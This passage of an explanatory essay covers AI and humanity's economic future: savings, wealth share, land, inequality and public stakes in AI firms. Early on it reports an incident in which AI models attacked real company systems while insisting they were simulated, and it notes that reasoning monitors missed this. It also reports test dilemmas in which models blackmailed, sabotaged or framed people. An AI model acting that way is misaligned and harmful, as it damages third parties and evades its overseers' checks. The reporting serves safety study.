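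The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, though it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite clear signs that they were real. It mostly continued when researchers made the signs clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

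Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that they were pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercise, or that they tried to hide what they had done. They were also instructed to break into something, which most work doesn't involve. The company searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious, although in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar.

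People also reason this way about property they want. A developer who would profit from a vacant-looking house may be quick to decide that its owner has abandoned it. AIs with the same habit could take a great deal from humans while sincerely believing that they respected property. Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another, but other AIs might not stop them. New monitors that Anthropic tried out for reading a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

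In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

### Can developers train AIs to care?

Developers do not have to accept the values a model picks up from human text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to improve how older Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

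Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on examples of an AI behaving well in very similar stories reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them to about 1 percent. A set one twenty-eighth that size worked equally well, even though it contained conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

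This suggests that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But the training that most closely resembled the test did little to improve behaviour in separate audits. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think it then fell back on what it had learned from other texts, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Good conduct that depends on a name might not last once AIs start firms and build their own successors.

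Other researchers have found that such training carries over less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after the company trained it to reason. In realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, which may explain the different results.

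In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might therefore learn to be considerate to its users but not to a landowner it never meets.

Even people who admire current models share this concern. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) imagined choosing between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each reach after careful reflection. He thought the choice was close but that he would probably pick Claude's. He was still very worried about the alignment of future models.

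### AIs that act for themselves

All these experiments involve AIs that work for someone else and that humans can retrain or switch off. Hume's problem arises when humans can no longer do either. Researchers can simulate that situation, but a capable AI may detect the simulation. Researchers also cannot safely give an AI real power over humans to see what it does.

Bad behaviour in these tests is therefore more informative than good behaviour. If an AI ignores other people's property while humans can still correct it, there is little reason to expect it to be more careful later. An AI that behaves well may care about people, or it may only have learned what its developers reward. An AI that owned a business would also face temptations that today's models do not, because it could keep what it took.

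Competition could also weed out generous AIs. Suppose selfish AIs reinvest everything they earn and double their wealth each month, as in Hanson's fastest forecasts. Generous AIs start with the same wealth and earn at the same rate, but give 10 percent of their earnings to humans, so their wealth grows by only 90 percent a month. After a year they have 54 percent as much wealth as the selfish AIs, and after five years less than 5 percent.

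AIs that gave away only 0.1 percent of their earnings would do much better, and after five years they would still have 97 percent as much as the selfish AIs. Those donations might be enough for humans. After a year of monthly doublings, 0.1 percent of the economy's output would be about four times what the whole world produced at the start. At unchanged prices, humanity could live very well on that.

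A little goodwill from AIs could therefore help humans a lot, if it lasted and selfish AIs did not take what humans were given. But AIs would decide what counted as helping. They might give humans excellent medical care and small flats, and use the rest of the land for something they valued more. A landowner who wanted to keep her field would still need AIs to respect her title to it.

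## Could humans become poor without any law being broken?

The landowner could become poor even if AIs respected her title and no government taxed her more heavily than it taxed AI firms. This would happen if the prices of the things she needs rose faster than her income. People who own nothing could become poor sooner.

### How far would small savings go?

If Hanson is right that asset values could double every month along with the economy, tiny savings could support a person for life. For example, if prices stayed the same, a woman with no wages who had to pay $2,000 at the end of each month would need only $2,000 in savings, which would double to $4,000 before each payment and leave her with $2,000 after it.

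- If she starts with $2,100, she has $2,200 left after the first month's bills and $2,400 after the second. After a year she has more than $400,000.
- If she starts with $1,900, she has $1,800 left after the first month and $1,600 after the second. In the fifth month she can't pay.

A gift of $200 at the start would have made her as rich in the second case as in the first. A little charity or insurance could therefore keep many people out of poverty, but it would have to reach them early. Real savings don't grow this smoothly, so one bad month early on would ruin someone who started just above the line.

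The example depends on very fast growth. At a return of 5 percent a year, she would need $480,000 to cover the same bills. If wages collapsed years before growth took off, people with modest savings might spend them all in the meantime.

### Why the human share of wealth could shrink

A saver can get richer every year and still fall behind. Suppose humans start with nine times as much wealth as AIs, and both earn the same return. Humans spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, while AIs reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows three percentage points a year more slowly than AI wealth, whatever the return is. After t years, humans have

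9 × e^(−0.03t)

times as much wealth as AIs. The two are equal when t is ln 9 ÷ 0.03, or about 73 years. Humans have a hundredth as much as AIs when t is ln 900 ÷ 0.03, or about 227 years. At a return of 5 percent, the amounts are as follows.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 percent |
| 73 | 388 | 385 | 50 percent |
| 150 | 1,808 | 18,080 | 9 percent |
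| 227 | 8,430 | 850,000 | 1 percent |

Humans become 94 times richer over this period because they earn 5 percent on their wealth and spend only 3 percent of it. If the return were below 3 percent, their wealth would shrink.

How soon AIs become richer than humans depends heavily on how much humans spend. If humans never spent more than they did in the first year, they would keep more than three-quarters of all wealth indefinitely, because their spending would become a tiny part of their income. Few people stay that frugal as they get richer. At the other extreme, if wealth doubled every month and humans spent a tenth of what they earned, AIs would catch up in about three and a half years and have a hundred times as much wealth as humans after eleven years.

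In these examples, AIs own a tenth of all wealth from the start. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that they would acquire capital even if humans owned everything at first. An AI that runs a business knows more than its human investors about what the business can earn, so it can keep some of the gain. If 1 percent of human wealth passes to AIs in each round of investment and none returns, humans own half of everything after 69 rounds and a hundredth after 458. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates. If humans kept half of their share in each round, it would fall below a hundredth after seven rounds.

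His precedent is the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital when the Industrial Revolution began. Much of the growth came from factories, railways and other new kinds of capital, and many of the industrialists who profited had started with a small loan. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of every new business, but even today investors can't do that, because ordinary index funds leave out start-ups and other private companies.

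One reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this overlooks the families who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. A third made the stronger objection that if a share of the industrialists had worked loyally for the aristocrats, the aristocrats would have kept that share of the new wealth. AIs that invested faithfully for human owners could likewise keep a share for them, so the leak Millidge describes requires AIs that keep money for themselves.

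Millidge expects most people's living standards to rise even as their share of wealth shrinks, so humans would lose influence without becoming poor.

### Land, energy and food

A shrinking share of the economy can make people poor if they have to bid against AIs for something scarce. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop making some goods for humans because serving AIs would be more profitable. Other things could remain cheap, such as virtual entertainment or drugs that make people feel content.

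A family that starts with $100,000 in the economy shown in the table and spends 3 percent of its wealth a year would spend $3,000 at first, including $1,000 on food. If food prices rise as fast as total wealth, food would take up the family's whole budget after about a century. After 227 years, the family would have $9.4 million and could spend $281,000 a year, but the same food would cost about $8.6 million.

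Prices might rise that fast even if land stayed a small part of the economy. Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. If those resources were all land, and the economy grew a thousandfold while their share stayed the same, the average rent per acre would also rise a thousandfold, because the amount of land is fixed. If the share fell to 0.5 percent, rents would still rise a hundredfold. Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

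An average can hide large differences, though. Wheat fields become expensive only if AIs want them or their substitutes, and better technology could grow the same food on less land. Food production could then depend more on energy. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a factory turned electricity into food and wasted nine-tenths of the energy, feeding one person would take a steady kilowatt, roughly what one advanced AI chip uses. A person would have to pay as much for that electricity as an AI firm would pay to run another chip.

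Humans could protect themselves by owning scarce resources such as land. A woman with enough farmland to feed herself would not go hungry if land became expensive, and she could rent out any spare land at a high price. Hanson expects humans to control most of the Earth outside the em cities. He thinks ems could easily buy that land but would not bother, as long as they had enough energy, raw materials and cooling. Other AIs might want more room. Millidge thinks human survival will depend partly on whether AIs find it easier to expand elsewhere than to price humans out of resources such as energy. He expects large-scale building in space to take centuries, so AIs might compete with humans on Earth for a long time before then.

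Owning land would protect a family only as long as the family kept it. An heir who sold the farm and spent the money would have no wages with which to buy it back. She might also sell for too little, and the sale would still be legal. One of Millidge's readers warned that AIs could get more out of people than we would expect from today's economy, because people can be talked into deals they would otherwise think unfair.

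A farmer also needs fertiliser, spare parts and medicine. Those markets would not disappear just because they became a small part of the economy. Firms still make saddles, although hardly anyone travels by horse. But the farmer's suppliers would have to pay the same high prices for energy and materials as everyone else, and their human customers would have to cover those costs.

### Who would have anything to retire on?

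Most people own no farmland, and many own very little of anything. According to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, about 41 percent of adults in 56 countries and territories have less than $10,000 in net assets. These 1.6 billion people hold 0.6 percent of the wealth, an average of about $2,000 each. The 1.5 percent who have more than $1 million hold 48.4 percent. The sample leaves out most African countries, so the share of the world's adults with less than $10,000 is probably higher.

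The share of adults with less than $10,000 has fallen from almost three-quarters in 2000, though some of that fall is due to inflation. Still, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of humanity owns three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half owns 2 percent. Fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the entire poorer half.

Even $2,000 would grow into a fortune in Hanson's fastest forecast, but few poor people own assets that would grow that way. A family's motorcycle would not gain value just because AI companies did, and a hut in a village of no interest to AI firms might not either. Cash would lose value if prices rose.

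Americans are much richer on average, but many own no part of the companies that would do the work. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of households held 1.1 percent of these assets in the first quarter of 2026. That figure leaves out workplace pensions, which give some of these households a stake in the stock market.

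The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is one of the worst assets to own in an automated economy, because it doesn't help make robots or the luxuries that the very rich will want. Little of its value comes from the land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Still, homeowners pay no rent, which could matter a great deal if land became expensive, though they would need another source of income to buy food.

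### Why inequality might keep growing

In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel revive the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than others and earn higher returns. They think he was mostly wrong about the past, because when people build more hammers than there are hands to use them, each extra hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, so wages rise. Robots that can work without humans would remove this check on concentration. Extra robots would still be useful, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

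They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for share ownership. They suggest that income inequality might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return after full automation. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

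Wealth inequality could rise further if the rich saved more or invested better. Small investors already miss much of the early growth of AI companies because these companies stay private for years. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025.

Trammell and Patel also expect inheritance to become more important. Today's retirees saved from their wages, and young people without rich parents can still do the same. In a fully automated economy, a child would start with whatever her parents gave her and could never work her way up. One generation that spent everything would leave all its descendants poor. They suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spend their wealth, although their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries.

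In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes the starting point, arguing that labour's share of income falls to zero only under extreme conditions. Unless machines replace workers perfectly, capital would have to grow without limit for that to happen. Investors add to capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year as better models appear, and investors want another 3 percent, capital must earn 33 percent a year however much of it already exists. Otherwise, capital eventually stops growing and workers keep some of the income.

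If Albrecht is right, many humans could keep living on their wages and would not need to be retirees. His argument offers little reassurance to humans whose work no longer pays enough to live on. It also implies that small investors could lose most of their investment if they spent all the income from their chips without replacing them. Chips bought for $10,000 that lost 30 percent of their value each year would be worth about $1,700 after five years.

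Ben Thompson wonders why ownership would matter if robots could meet every material want. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81 percent of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and about 1 percent do now, yet food has become far cheaper. He expects people to find new work because humans want things made by other humans. Cheap robots would make many goods cheap, but they would not create more land, and their owners would still need a reason to grow food for people who could not pay.

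Zvi Mowshowitz thinks inequality among humans is the wrong worry. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort, as long as humans could still collect it. His larger objection is that Trammell and Patel assume humans will keep owning the capital. They discuss charitable trusts as possible owners of a growing share, but not AIs.

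The essay has a serious gap on this question. According to the essay, the future will belong to those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves to a plan. Humans would start with more wealth, but AIs could probably save more and stick to a plan more easily. If so, the essay's argument that a patient billionaire's heirs will end up richer than everyone else also implies that AIs will end up richer than those heirs.

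### Public stakes in AI companies

If few people own shares in AI companies, governments could hold some on the public's behalf, as several American politicians and executives proposed in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the major AI companies and introduced a bill to create a $7 trillion fund. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump was also considering stakes in leading companies, and that OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" while Anthropic stayed out. Later that month, Trump said a government stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5 percent stake in each leading company (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies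 to give the US government*).

A $7 trillion fund would hold roughly $20,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. If it paid out 5 percent a year, each person would get about $1,000. A 5 percent stake in the same companies would pay each person about $100. Nobody could live on either sum today, but the payments would rise with the companies' profits. If AI firms became a hundred times more valuable because they had replaced most workers, the larger stake could pay each person $100,000 a year.

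A fund might also own the wrong companies. Trammell and Patel point out that the developers of a new technology have usually earned less from it than the owners of whatever it makes more valuable. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded goods rather than to the railway companies. A fund that held only today's AI developers could miss chipmakers, power stations, land and firms that do not exist yet.

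Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that depended on AI profits might hesitate to restrict the firms that earned them. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds Sanders cites are poor models because AI companies differ too much from the industries behind those funds. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends", which they think critics overlook.

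Politicians would decide how much a public fund paid out, as they do with other transfers. Alaska's fund, which the state built from oil revenue, pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half.

These proposals would also do nothing for people outside the United States, who make up more than nine in ten of the world's population. Poor countries have grown by combining cheap labour with imported machines and methods, and Trammell and Patel expect this way of catching up to fail once machines no longer need workers. Countries with valuable minerals or energy would have something to sell, but foreigners often own much of it. In South Africa, they own about half of the natural resources.
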